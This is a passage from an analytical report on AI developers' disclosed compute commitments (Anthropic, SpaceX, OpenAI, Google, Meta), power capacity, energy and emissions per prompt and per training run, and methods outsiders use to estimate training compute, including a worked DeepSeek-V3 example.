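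The SpaceXAI contracts are much less binding than Amazon's, although their headline figure of $120.5 billion is larger. Anthropic expects to pay about $3.1 billion a month once it has all the capacity, which it expects in December 2026. After the initial periods end in January and March 2027, it could end the contracts with 90 days' notice, which would cost about $9 billion at that rate.

The Broadcom figure depends on whether it includes interest. Parekh gives about $161 billion, while Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, reports five-year lease payments of $125.2 billion excluding interest. These may well be the same leases. Paying off $125.2 billion in monthly instalments over five years at 9% interest would cost about $156 billion. The 9% rate comes from a separate financing agreement between the two companies, so the calculation only shows that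 interest could account for most of the gap.

Earlier press reports are hard to match with the contracts. Zinner's newsletter had cited a report that Anthropic would spend $200 billion with Google over five years, but the S-1 gave a minimum of $114.5 billion over just over seven years. The larger figure could have included TPU agreements that the cloud minimum leaves out, or it could have been wrong. Zinner declines to call the filing a correction.

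### Why the totals differ

Totals between $542 billion and $895 billion have circulated for Anthropic's commitments. Much of the difference comes from what each one includes.

Forlini's range of $542–567 billion is the sum of two figures from the October S-1: $417 billion for contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, and an estimated $125–150 billion for later TPU capacity. Forlini treats the $417 billion as a deal signed on 31 December 2025, but it more likely refers to contracts signed after that date, when Anthropic's last audited financial year ended. It can't include every contract in full, because contracts with the five suppliers named in the table totaled about $551 billion at October's figures.

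The total in a leaked draft of the S-1 was $750 billion, which Parekh explained in an earlier newsletter included up to $150 billion of deals that Anthropic was still negotiating. Anthropic left its total blank in the public version a week later. Parekh then added up the contracts and got roughly $800 billion, as did Mowshowitz (2026) in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Zinner warns against treating any such sum as the amount Anthropic must pay, because it combines minimum payments, contracts that either side can cancel, and payments that depend on future deliveries.

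Anthropic disclosed on 2 November that it had signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure, including deals made after the end of September. This is the best figure for the total at that date because it comes from the company and is clearly defined. It excludes a further $150–175 billion of estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is presumably an update of the estimate for later TPU capacity. Adding it would bring the total above $1 trillion.

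The total is also a poor guide to near-term spending. According to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026), a note from an investment firm, Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, or about 8% of the total, and to incur nearly half of the total by the end of 2030. In the same note, about $213.8 billion relates to contracts that carry a right to cancel or conditions that must be met before they start. Without those contracts, the total would be about $682 billion.

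Even $69.8 billion in a year would be a large increase. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, a rate of close to $40 billion a year. It had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, before the share offering, so it should be able to pay the bills due in the next year. It is less certain that Anthropic can pay later bills, such as the minimum payment it owes Google in 2033. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, contrasts these fixed obligations with Anthropic's customers, who can leave at any time.

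Suppliers are also financing some of Anthropic's spending on compute. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes contracts attached to the S-1 in which Broadcom agreed to up to $42 billion of notes to cover Anthropic's rent for chips. The interest builds up over time, so Anthropic does not have to pay it in cash as it goes. Google offers up to $20 billion of further financing, and Amazon offers up to $15 billion, which it releases in steps of $5 billion as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. Anthropic can therefore use chips well before it has paid for them with its own cash, so its cash payments in a given year could understate how much compute it used.

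### SpaceX's capital expenditure

Much of SpaceX's spending on compute appears as capital expenditure because the company owns chips and data centres. Its capital expenditure nearly doubled to $20.74 billion in 2025, and more than half went to its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*. Futurum Group's *SpaceX S-1* puts AI capital expenditure at $7.72 billion in the first quarter of 2026, 76% of that quarter's total.

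SpaceX spent $7.72 billion on equipment, more than twice Anthropic's compute bill of about $3.3 billion for the same quarter, but it was not necessarily using more than twice as much compute. A company that buys a chip records the full price as capital expenditure straight away, then spreads that price over the chip's useful life in its profit and loss account. A company that rents the chip records only the rent for the period. SpaceX's spending bought equipment for years of future use, some of which may not yet have been switched on, whereas Anthropic's bill mostly covered three months of use.

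Some of the chips that SpaceX's accounts record as AI investment now run a competitor's models rather than SpaceXAI's own. Under the $1.25 billion monthly contract in the May S-1, Anthropic gets full use of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*.

At the full rate, the contract with Anthropic brings SpaceX $3.75 billion a quarter. SpaceX's AI segment had an operating loss of $2.469 billion in the quarter before the contract began. In October, SpaceX announced its first profit as a listed company, which Parekh attributes to the AI business. Rent from Anthropic presumably helped, so the segment's improving results are poor evidence of how popular Grok is or how much compute went into it.

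By October, Anthropic had signed further agreements that raised the contract's expected monthly payment from the $1.25 billion given in the May filing to about $3.1 billion, and its maximum from about $45 billion to $120.5 billion.

### OpenAI's leaked accounts

The journalist Ed Zitron made OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 public, and the Financial Times verified them. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, treats the figures as reported rather than filed. OpenAI did not publish the accounts itself or add the explanations that an S-1 would require.

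OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Its net loss was $60.4 billion, but about $39 billion of that arose outside its operations. The net loss is therefore the least useful of these figures for estimating compute, as with Anthropic's first-half loss.

The $34 billion includes salaries and marketing as well as compute. OpenAI paid nearly $17 billion of it to Microsoft, its largest compute supplier, which is a better indication of its compute spending. That amount may include the share of OpenAI's revenue to which Microsoft has been entitled, and it excludes capacity that OpenAI rented from other companies. The payments therefore suggest a compute bill in the tens of billions of dollars but do not set a firm upper or lower limit.

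Microsoft also received about 81% of OpenAI's cost of revenue, which is the cost of delivering products to paying customers. For a company like OpenAI, much of this is inference compute. R&D is reported separately, so the split is similar to Anthropic's, and it is equally unclear what share of R&D went into a final training run.

### Google and Meta

Google and Meta have filed accounts for years, but their filings are less informative about AI laboratories than Anthropic's single S-1. Neither company has reported its AI laboratory as a separate segment. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has divided its results into Google Services, Google Cloud and a group of smaller ventures, and Meta has divided its results into social apps and virtual-reality products. SpaceX, by contrast, reports its AI business as a separate segment.

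Each company reports capital expenditure for the whole group, including buildings, network equipment and ordinary servers as well as AI chips. Meta also uses AI chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, and Google also uses them for search and video. An increase in capital expenditure could reflect a larger training run for Gemini or more computing for YouTube, and the total does not show which.

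Google also buys chips for other developers to use. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, calculates that Anthropic's minimum payments to Google average about $16.5 billion a year. Google has to build or rent data centres to supply Anthropic, and this spending can appear in the same capital expenditure figure as a data centre for Google DeepMind. Attributing the whole figure to Gemini would count compute that Anthropic uses as Google DeepMind's.

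Capital expenditure can also understate the laboratory's compute. It generally leaves out capacity rented by the hour, which companies record as an operating cost. The TPU systems that Anthropic leases through Broadcom need not appear in Google's capital expenditure, although Google designed the chips. This year's figure also excludes equipment bought in earlier years, even if it is still used to train models. Group capital expenditure therefore gives neither a reliable maximum nor a reliable minimum for the laboratory's compute in a given year.

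### Looking for chips in the sellers' filings

Developers' filings disclose more about who supplies their chips than about how many they use. Anthropic states that it uses Amazon's Trainium chips, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from Nvidia and AMD, and that its own software distributes work among them. Forlini's account of the S-1 doesn't give a chip count for any of the four types.

Sellers' filings could in principle fill this gap. American accounting rules require a company to disclose when a single customer provides at least 10% of its revenue, but not to name that customer, and Nvidia's reports identify large customers by letters. Many of Nvidia's direct customers are manufacturers that build the chips into servers, which cloud companies then buy and rent to AI developers. If one of these manufacturers accounts for a large share of sales, Nvidia depends on it, but the chips may end up with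 several AI developers.

Cape Fear Advisors compared Anthropic's amended prospectus of 10 November with everything its business partners had filed with the SEC in 2026. It found 18 relationships, counting an investment and a supply contract with the same company separately. Both sides named each other in only four, with Amazon, Broadcom, SpaceX and the data-centre company Nscale. In eight others, including with Nvidia, only Anthropic named the partner. In another four, only the partner named Anthropic.

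One of those four is Akamai, which runs a network for delivering web content. Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion to Akamai over seven years, a little over 1% of its total commitments, but doesn't mention the contract in its prospectus. The contract is worth about 39% of Akamai's revenue each year, and Akamai told investors that it was "no longer immaterial".

Cape Fear Advisors found a similar pattern among seven suppliers. The four whose contracts with Anthropic were worth at least 39% of their revenue each year all named it in a 2026 filing. Alphabet and Microsoft, at 4.1% and 2.1%, did not, and Alphabet referred only to "a private company". Amazon was the exception. It named Anthropic even though the contract was worth 1.5% of its revenue. Seven companies are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense because a contract matters more to shareholders when it is a larger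 share of revenue. Alphabet's contract is more than ten times the size of Akamai's but makes much less difference to Alphabet's shareholders.

Whether a company names its customer can also depend on the type of filing. Broadcom named Anthropic in April in an 8-K, the form for announcing an important event, but called it "our customer" in its quarterly report. SpaceX named Anthropic throughout its prospectus, then called it "Customer B" in a quarterly report. A researcher who read only the regular reports could miss that the customer was Anthropic, even though the contract is worth about 63% of SpaceX's revenue each year.

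Anthropic's relationship with CoreWeave, which rents out Nvidia GPUs, is even harder to trace. Cape Fear Advisors found it only in press releases and an investor presentation, not in either company's formal filings. Adding up the named contracts would therefore miss some of Anthropic's suppliers, and even a complete list would give each contract's value rather than the number of chips.

### From dollars back to FLOP

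To estimate training compute from a company's compute bill, an outsider needs to know the chips' hourly price, speed and utilisation. If a company spent $1 billion renting H100s at an assumed price of $2 to $4 an hour, it would get between 250 million and 500 million chip-hours. At the usual utilisation of 20–60%, those hours would amount to between 1.8 × 10^26 and 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP, which is about a third to about twice Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute.

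This example is simpler than Anthropic's situation because it uses one type of chip. Anthropic pays for four, with different speeds and prices, and has not published how its spending divides among them. The prices it pays also vary with the length of the contract, as they did in the third quarter of 2026. When a supplier is also an investor and lender, the price may reflect those other dealings. Amazon, for example, can recover some of its loans to Anthropic by paying less for services it buys from the company.

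Companies also report spending by quarter, while work on a model can begin long before its release and overlap with work on other models. The R&D compute spending in Anthropic's third-quarter accounts could have gone toward Claude Fable 5.1, its successor Fable 5.2, smaller models or research that never produced a model.

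## What do developers publish about power and energy use?

A power figure is a more direct guide than a compute bill to how much computing a company can do, because the price of computing depends on the contract, while the power a chip draws depends mostly on its design. Developers have published a few figures each for the power of a fleet or site, the electricity used to answer one prompt, and the energy and emissions of training a model. Nearly all of these disclosures are voluntary, so each company chooses what to count.

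### OpenAI's power series

The best-known power figures come from a blog post by OpenAI's chief financial officer. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) put the company's compute at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025. Friar argued that revenue follows compute, noting that annualised revenue had grown from $2 billion to more than $20 billion over the same period. According to Epoch AI, no other frontier developer had disclosed its power capacity over time as of September 2026.

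Friar gave figures by year, without specific dates. Epoch AI interprets them as year-end figures, which seems likely. If 1.9 gigawatts was instead the 2025 average, the fleet was considerably larger by December, because it was tripling annually.

Friar also didn't specify whether the figures cover only the computing equipment (IT power) or cooling and electrical losses too. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a 90% chance that they cover only IT power. If they also include cooling and electrical losses, the equipment itself would have had only 1.1 to 1.7 gigawatts in 2025. Epoch AI also thinks the figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models in its own products. Including those chips could raise the total by as much as a quarter, or nearly half a gigawatt.

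Rounding matters most for the earliest year. Friar's growth figure of 9.5 times is 1.9 divided by 0.2, but the 0.2 could have been rounded from anything between 0.15 and 0.25, so the true growth over the two years could have been from about 7 to 13 times.

Since then, OpenAI has mostly given forecasts of its power. According to Quartz (2026), it repeated the 1.9-gigawatt figure in an April 2026 memo to investors and forecast a "low-double-digit" number of gigawatts within a year and 30 by 2030. Friar's follow-up post in July, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026), covers prices and efficiency but gives no new power figure. The 1.9-gigawatt figure is therefore almost a year old, and it is now a large underestimate if the fleet has kept tripling.

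The usual figure for Anthropic also comes from the April memo. In *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*, Kim reports that OpenAI put Anthropic at 1.4 gigawatts in 2025, 3 to 4 by the end of 2026 and 7 to 8 by the end of 2027. OpenAI was trying to persuade investors that it had more compute than Anthropic, so it had a reason to choose low numbers. However, Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025, which suggests that 1.4 gigawatts is too high. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have spent less because it used cheaper chips or added much of its capacity late in the year, and allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 gigawatts.

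### Planned, contracted and operating power

Most gigawatt figures in the news are for data centres that don't exist yet. OpenAI announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) that it had passed its goal of "securing" 10 gigawatts in the United States, with more than three of them added in the previous 90 days. Nobody can build data centres that quickly, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) confirms that the 10 gigawatts are signed contracts. The total is more than five times the power that OpenAI reported for 2025.

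The table below groups the main figures by status. Operating power is available now, contracted power is covered by a signed agreement, and planned power is only a company's stated intention.

| Capacity | Power | Status | Who gave the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, whole fleet, 2025 | About 1.9 GW | Operating | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, whole fleet, 2025 | 1.4 GW | Operating | OpenAI, estimating a rival |
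| SpaceX, Colossus and Colossus II | "Gigawatt-scale" | Operating | SpaceX |
| OpenAI, United States, April 2026 | More than 10 GW | Contracted | OpenAI |
| OpenAI, Pike County, Ohio | About 8 GW | Contracted, first 0.8 GW expected in 2028 | OpenAI |
| Anthropic, from Amazon | Up to 5 GW | Contracted | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, Google TPUs through Broadcom | About 3.5 GW | Contracted, from 2027 | Investor's summary |
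| Meta, Hyperion site in Louisiana | Up to 5 GW | Planned | Meta, July 2025 |
| OpenAI, whole fleet, 2030 | 30 GW | Planned | OpenAI |

The Broadcom figure comes from InterCapital, an investment company, so it is less reliable than a figure from either party to the deal. Smaller contracts continue to appear. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports one such contract, a six-year agreement that OpenAI signed in November.

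OpenAI's Ohio agreement shows how much contracted power can differ from operating power. OpenAI (2026) expects construction to last until 2032, and most of the site needs new power plants, transmission lines, permits and financing. OpenAI will pay for each part only once the owner, SB Energy, completes it. The site will count as operating when the first 800 megawatts, a tenth of its planned capacity, open in 2028.

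The site's reported size also depends on what people count. OpenAI gives about 8 gigawatts of IT power, while *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) gives 10 gigawatts. Cooling and electrical losses would explain the difference if they add 25% to the IT power, which is within the normal range.

According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*, OpenAI paused a project in the UK because of energy costs and dropped a site in Norway, and an expansion of its Texas site did not go ahead.

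Even when a site is running, its owner may not be the one using it. SpaceX claims in its S-1 that Colossus and Colossus II form the first coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster, according to a summary by the investor Tunguz, but Anthropic now rents all of Colossus 1.

All of these figures are for power capacity, and developers have published much less about energy use. OpenAI has promised annual reports on energy use at the Ohio site, and in an August letter it offered to give Texas information about its projects' electricity and water use (OpenAI, 2026). Such reports could show how heavily the company runs its equipment, which a capacity figure cannot.

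### The electricity behind a prompt

For years the most common figure for the energy used by a ChatGPT request was 3 watt-hours, ten times the figure for a Google search. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) traced it to a 2023 interview with John Hennessy, the chairman of Google's parent company, who said that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Someone then multiplied Google's 2009 estimate of 0.3 watt-hours per search by ten. Hennessy was talking about cost, not energy, and had no connection to OpenAI. Of the 100 news articles examined in the paper, 53 used the 3 watt-hour figure or the comparison with a search.

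Developers began to publish their own figures in the summer of 2025. Google's was the most carefully defined. Elsworth and colleagues at Google, in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, measured the company's own servers and found that the median text prompt in the Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours. They broke it down as follows:

- 0.14 watt-hours for the TPUs that run the model
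- 0.06 for the ordinary processors and memory in the host machines
- 0.02 for idle machines that Google keeps ready for busy periods
- 0.02 for cooling and other data-centre overhead

If Google had counted only the active TPUs in heavily used machines, as some earlier studies did, the result would have been 0.10 watt-hours. Google left out the energy used by the user's device, the internet connection and the model's training.

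Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a blog post that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 watt-hours. He didn't give a method, name the model or list what the figure covers. His figure is close to Google's, but the two aren't really comparable, because Google's is a median and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether Altman's average includes idle machines or cooling.

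The figure of 0.34 watt-hours per prompt accounts for only a small share of OpenAI's fleet power. OpenAI said in July 2025 that ChatGPT received 2.5 billion prompts a day. At 0.34 watt-hours each, those prompts would need an average of about 35 megawatts, which is 6% of the 0.6 gigawatts that OpenAI had reported for 2024 and a smaller share of the fleet it had by summer 2025. Yet Epoch AI finds that about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to inference. Either most of that inference went to something other than ordinary chat, such as other companies' use of the models, or the 0.34 figure leaves out much of the energy that a prompt uses.

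In July 2025, the French developer Mistral published a life-cycle study, which counts the impact of making the hardware as well as running it, with the consultancy Carbone 4 and France's environment agency. Mistral estimated that a 400-token answer from its assistant caused 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent, a unit that converts other greenhouse gases into carbon dioxide. Training Mistral Large 2 and running it for 18 months had caused 20,400 tonnes. Mistral's figure for an answer is 38 times Google's figure of 0.03 grams for a median Gemini prompt. This ratio can't be used to compare energy use, because the answers may have had different lengths and the companies counted different things. Mistral did not publish a figure in watt-hours.

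### Why a median prompt is a poor guide to agents and training

The median is the middle value, so it stays the same however much electricity the heaviest prompts use. Suppose 90 out of 100 prompts use 0.24 watt-hours each, and the other ten are long agent tasks that use 24 watt-hours each. The median is still 0.24 watt-hours, but the average is 2.6, and the ten agent tasks account for 92% of the electricity. Google's result fairly describes what a typical user did in 2025, but multiplying it by the number of prompts would not give Google's total energy use.

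Agents also account for a growing share of model output. OpenAI reports that agents working through its Codex tool produced 99.8% of the company's internal weekly output tokens by July 2026. OpenAI is an unusual workplace, but this kind of use is very different from one person typing one question.

*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a white paper on how companies should account for their use of AI, is the most useful successor to the 2025 figures. It compares electricity use across tasks and finds that it varies more than a hundredfold. The highest estimate, from a study by Jegham and colleagues, is more than 29 watt-hours for a long prompt to the most demanding models, about 120 times Google's median.

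The energy figures for reasoning models and agents are less reliable than those for chat, because the white paper multiplies the chatbot baseline by a factor from a separate efficiency benchmark instead of measuring agents at work. The white paper also cites a 2026 study by Oviedo and colleagues, which found that tests outside a company's own data centres overstate the energy of inference by 4 to 20 times because they miss savings from running at large scale, such as processing many requests together. A developer could resolve the uncertainty by publishing its electricity use per token for each model, but the white paper finds that such figures largely do not exist for frontier models.

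Per-prompt figures also go out of date quickly. Elsworth and colleagues reported that the energy used by a median Gemini prompt had fallen 33-fold in a year. Their figure of 0.24 watt-hours per prompt is from May 2025, and Google's models and how people use them have changed a lot since.

Training uses separate energy, before anyone sends a prompt. To express that energy per prompt, an outsider would have to divide it by the total number of prompts or tokens the model will ever handle. No frontier developer discloses that total for any model. The white paper gives the example of a company that spends $100,000 a year on a frontier model. Training accounts for 32% to 56% of emissions in that example, depending on the assumed total.

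### Energy and emissions of training

Meta has published more about the energy of training than most large developers. Its model card for Llama 3.3, a 70-billion-parameter model from December 2024, gives 11,390 tonnes of emissions for training by one accounting method and zero by another. The larger figure is the total for the three sizes of the earlier Llama 3.1 (420, 2,040 and 8,930 tonnes), which Meta repeated in the text of the new card. The table in the same card lists 2,040 tonnes for Llama 3.3. Luccioni and colleagues correctly attribute the 11,390 tonnes to the Llama 3 family.

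Meta calculated these emissions from chip-hours. Training the three Llama 3.1 models took 39.3 million hours on H100s, which would have used about 27,500 megawatt-hours at the chips' rated 700 watts. This estimate is based on maximum power, not metered use, and leaves out most of the other hardware in each server. The highest training energy in Luccioni and colleagues' comparison is 3,500 megawatt-hours, for Llama 4 Scout, which matches 5 million chip-hours at 700 watts. On the same basis, Meta's published figures imply about 21,600 megawatt-hours for the largest Llama 3.1 model, about six times the highest figure in that comparison.

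A model's reported emissions can depend as much on what the company counts as on the model's size. For BLOOM, an open model from 2022, researchers estimated 24.7 tonnes of CO2 equivalent from the electricity used directly for training, and 50.5 tonnes when they included idle equipment and hardware manufacturing.

In 2019, Strubell and colleagues published a more famous estimate, that one project had emitted 284 tonnes, about as much as five cars over their lifetimes. It covered an automated search through many possible model designs, which is R&D compute, but journalists took it as the emissions from training an AI model. It was an outside estimate based on average data centres and typical hardware. Google researchers later used the company's own data and calculated a figure 88 times lower.

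No comparable figure exists for GPT-6 Astra. The 100,000 Nvidia chips that OpenAI mentioned would draw about 0.2 gigawatts, assuming a little over 2 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the server. They would use roughly 150 gigawatt-hours in a month at full power, more than five times the chip energy of all three Llama 3.1 models. OpenAI has not said how long the run lasted, so the run's actual energy use could be much higher or lower.

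### Location-based and market-based emissions

Meta's card reports emissions of both 11,390 tonnes and zero for the same electricity. The location-based method multiplies the electricity used by the average emissions rate of the local grid. The market-based method accounts for electricity the company has bought on paper, through long-term contracts with wind or solar farms or through certificates that each represent a megawatt-hour of renewable power.

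If a training run uses 100 gigawatt-hours on a grid that emits 400 grams of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, its location-based emissions are 40,000 tonnes. If the developer also buys certificates for 100 gigawatt-hours of wind power, its market-based emissions are zero, even if that power was generated at a different time of day from the training. Meta reports zero market-based emissions because it buys enough renewable energy to match all the electricity it uses in a year.

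Supporters of market-based accounting say these purchases can help pay for new wind and solar farms, which location-based figures don't reflect. But a market-based figure of zero can't be used to estimate how much computation a developer did. A location-based figure allows a rough estimate. Meta's 11,390 tonnes and 27.5 gigawatt-hours imply about 414 grams per kilowatt-hour, which is plausible for American electricity. The reader has to know which grid the developer used, because carbon intensity varies more than fivefold between regions of the United States.

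Google's figure of 0.03 grams per prompt is market-based. On a grid emitting 400 grams per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would account for about 0.1 grams. The white paper describes a 47-fold reduction in the energy used by a Gemini prompt over a year, but Elsworth and colleagues reported that figure for market-based emissions from electricity. Energy use fell 33-fold, and cleaner purchased electricity accounted for the rest of the fall in emissions.

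Both methods become harder to apply when a data centre generates its own power. The local grid's average emissions do not cover electricity that never passes through the grid. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use*, developers of roughly 30% of planned American data-centre capacity intend to generate their own power, and natural gas would supply nearly 75% of that.

### How many models have published figures?

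Luccioni and colleagues sorted 754 notable models released between 2010 and early 2025 by what their developers had made public. They counted disclosure as direct if the developer reported energy or emissions, and as indirect if it published training compute or released the model's parameters, so that others could estimate the impact of training or use. The remaining models had no disclosure.

No developer in the sample reported energy or emissions directly before 2019. Direct disclosure peaked in 2022, at 10% of that year's models, and then fell as companies released more commercial models. By the first quarter of 2025, most new notable models had no disclosure at all.

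The indirect category includes even companies that release a model's parameters but publish nothing about its training, because others can run the model and measure how much electricity inference uses. They still can't tell how much energy was used to train it.

Luccioni and colleagues also examined model use in May 2025 on OpenRouter, a service that connects software to many companies' models. Models with direct disclosure handled 2% of the tokens, those with indirect disclosure 14%, and those with none 84%. OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, who can easily switch to open-weight models, unlike people using the ChatGPT app. Models with no disclosure therefore probably had an even larger share of AI use as a whole.

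Open models do not necessarily come with environmental figures either. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them, added a field for carbon emissions in 2022. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) reports that less than 0.2% of the site's model pages use it. The share of models with a published footprint may be higher. Meta, for example, puts its emissions in the text of its model cards, and many of the site's two million or so entries are copies or converted versions that involved no new training.

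Wang and colleagues then estimated the missing emissions for the 5,227 models with more than 5,000 downloads. Their estimate for training was about 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000. Meta's figure for three Llama 3.1 models equals almost a fifth of that, so a few figures from the largest developers would matter more to the total than a complete list of small models. The estimate excludes closed models such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude.

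### What a power figure can rule out

A company's power supply limits its computation because it cannot run more chips than it can power. Epoch AI converts OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts into about 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Running at their theoretical peak for a year, those chips would perform about 5 × 10^28 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic, or about 1.1 × 10^29 in 8-bit arithmetic, which is faster but less precise. OpenAI therefore could not have completed a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP in a year on the chips it had at the end of 2025.

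The ceiling is too high to reveal much about any real model. At 40% utilisation in 16-bit arithmetic, the same fleet could complete about forty training runs the size of Grok 4's in a year, if it did nothing else. It would also have used the same amount of power if it had spent the whole year answering ChatGPT users.

If a developer says where it trained a model, a figure for that site gives a tighter upper limit on the electricity used in training. OpenAI has said it trained GPT-5.5 in Abilene, Texas. But a developer can also use a site to serve customers and run experiments before, during or after a training run. Even a meter reading for the whole site would include the electricity for that work, and only OpenAI could say how much of the total went into training GPT-5.5.

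## How do outsiders estimate the figures that are not published?

Outsiders can estimate many of the missing figures from related public ones. They mostly use six methods, and the choice depends mainly on what the developer has published.

| Method | Result | Inputs | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters and tokens | Training compute of one model | Active parameters, training tokens | Token count |
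| Chips, time and utilisation | Training compute of one model | Number and type of chips, training time, utilisation | Utilisation and number format |
| Cost divided by price | Number of chips | Spending, price of an hour of chip time | Price |
| Power divided by power per chip | Number of chips | Power capacity, mix of chips | Mix of chips, and what the power figure covers |
| Satellite images and permits | Power capacity of one site | Buildings, cooling and electrical equipment | Whether the chips are running, and for whom |
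| Benchmark scores | Training compute of one model | Scores of that model and of models with known compute | Differences in data and training methods |

### Estimating the training compute of one model

The first method estimates training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Epoch AI explains the methods behind its database of AI models in *Estimation*. It prefers counting operations to working from chips, because a chip-based estimate usually requires guessing the chips' utilisation.

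The short formula is inexact even when both inputs are known. The original transformer, the 2017 model whose design underlies most of today's language models, had 213 million parameters and processed about 7.5 billion tokens in training. The formula gives 9.6 × 10^18 FLOP, but Epoch AI added up the operations in each layer and got 7.0 × 10^18. Most of the difference comes from about 62 million parameters in tables that convert tokens into lists of numbers. Looking up an entry takes almost no arithmetic, but the formula counts these parameters like any others. The tables make up a much smaller share of a frontier model, so the error there is usually small. Few developers of closed models publish a token count, which is a much bigger problem for these estimates.

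The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, utilisation and running time. OpenAI reported in 2020 that it had trained an image model called iGPT-L for roughly 2,500 V100-days, the equivalent of 2,500 Nvidia V100 chips running for one day. Epoch AI multiplied this by the 86,400 seconds in a day, a peak speed of 125 trillion FLOP per second per chip and an assumed utilisation of 30%, and got 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

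Epoch AI also had to assume the number format, meaning how many bits the chips used to store each number. Chips run faster with fewer bits, so the format determines which peak speed to use. For MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100, missing details about the format and chip settings could change the estimate by a factor of four. Utilisation usually adds less uncertainty, because Epoch AI finds it is typically 30–50% for large training runs.

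### DeepSeek-V3, calculated both ways

DeepSeek published enough about its V3 model for outsiders to use both methods. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the model uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters on each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. The short formula gives:

**6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP**

This covers pre-training, the main phase, in which the model learns to predict text. DeepSeek used 2.664 million hours of H800 time for it, which is about 54 days on its 2,048 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak speed for this kind of arithmetic but slower connections between chips. At full speed, the chips would have performed:

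**2.664 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 trillion FLOP per second ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP**

The two results agree if utilisation was about 35%. DeepSeek did not report its utilisation, so the calculation can't confirm that figure, but 35% is normal for a large run. If the published figures had implied 5% or 95%, at least one of them would probably have been wrong.

The 35% also depends on using the peak speed for 16-bit numbers. DeepSeek ran most of the model's matrix multiplications, which make up the bulk of the work, with 8-bit numbers. In theory this doubles the speed. Measured against the 8-bit peak of 1,979 trillion FLOP per second, utilisation was about 17%. Combining the 8-bit peak with the 35% figure would therefore give an estimate twice as high as it should be. Neither peak fits exactly, because DeepSeek kept the attention mechanism and some other parts at higher precision.

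The methods also differ in smaller ways. To save memory, DeepSeek discarded some intermediate results and recalculated them during the backward pass, and the short formula leaves out this extra work. After pre-training, DeepSeek spent another 124,000 chip-hours on extending the length of text the model could handle and on later training. Including these would add less than 5% to the chip-hours.

DeepSeek's well-known cost of $5.576 million doesn't provide a third check, because the company calculated it from the same chip-hours. It multiplied its total of 2.788 million chip-hours by an assumed rental price of $2 an hour.

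Few developers publish as much as DeepSeek. The table shows how the pre-training estimate would change if an outsider had to assume a value for one missing figure. The rows for training time, number format and price also use a utilisation of 35%.

| Missing figure | Assumption | Estimated training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | — | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Utilisation | 20–60% | 1.9–5.7 × 10^24 |
| Training time | One to four months on 2,048 chips | 1.8–7.4 × 10^24 |
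| Number format | 8-bit peak speed throughout | 6.6 × 10^24 |
| Price of chip time | $1.50–2.50 an hour, with a known cost of $5.328 million | 2.7–4.4 × 10^24 |
| Training tokens | 5–30 trillion | 1.1–6.7 × 10^24 |
| Active parameters | All 671 billion | 6.0 × 10^25 |

Using total parameters instead of active ones causes by far the largest error, giving an estimate 18 times the correct figure. For a closed model, an outsider usually has to guess several figures at once, and the errors multiply. If both utilisation and training time are unknown, the highest estimate would be 12 times the lowest.

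### From spending or power to a number of chips

Cost and power figures usually cover a whole company, so analysts use them to estimate the size of its fleet. Epoch AI used spending to estimate how much computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2024. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that Anthropic spent $2.5 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $6.8 billion in 2025. Spending was rising quickly, so Epoch AI estimated the annual rate at the turn of the year, about $3.6 billion. It then divided this by the 8,760 hours in a year and by an assumed price of $1.95 per H100-equivalent hour, which gave about 209,000 H100-equivalents.

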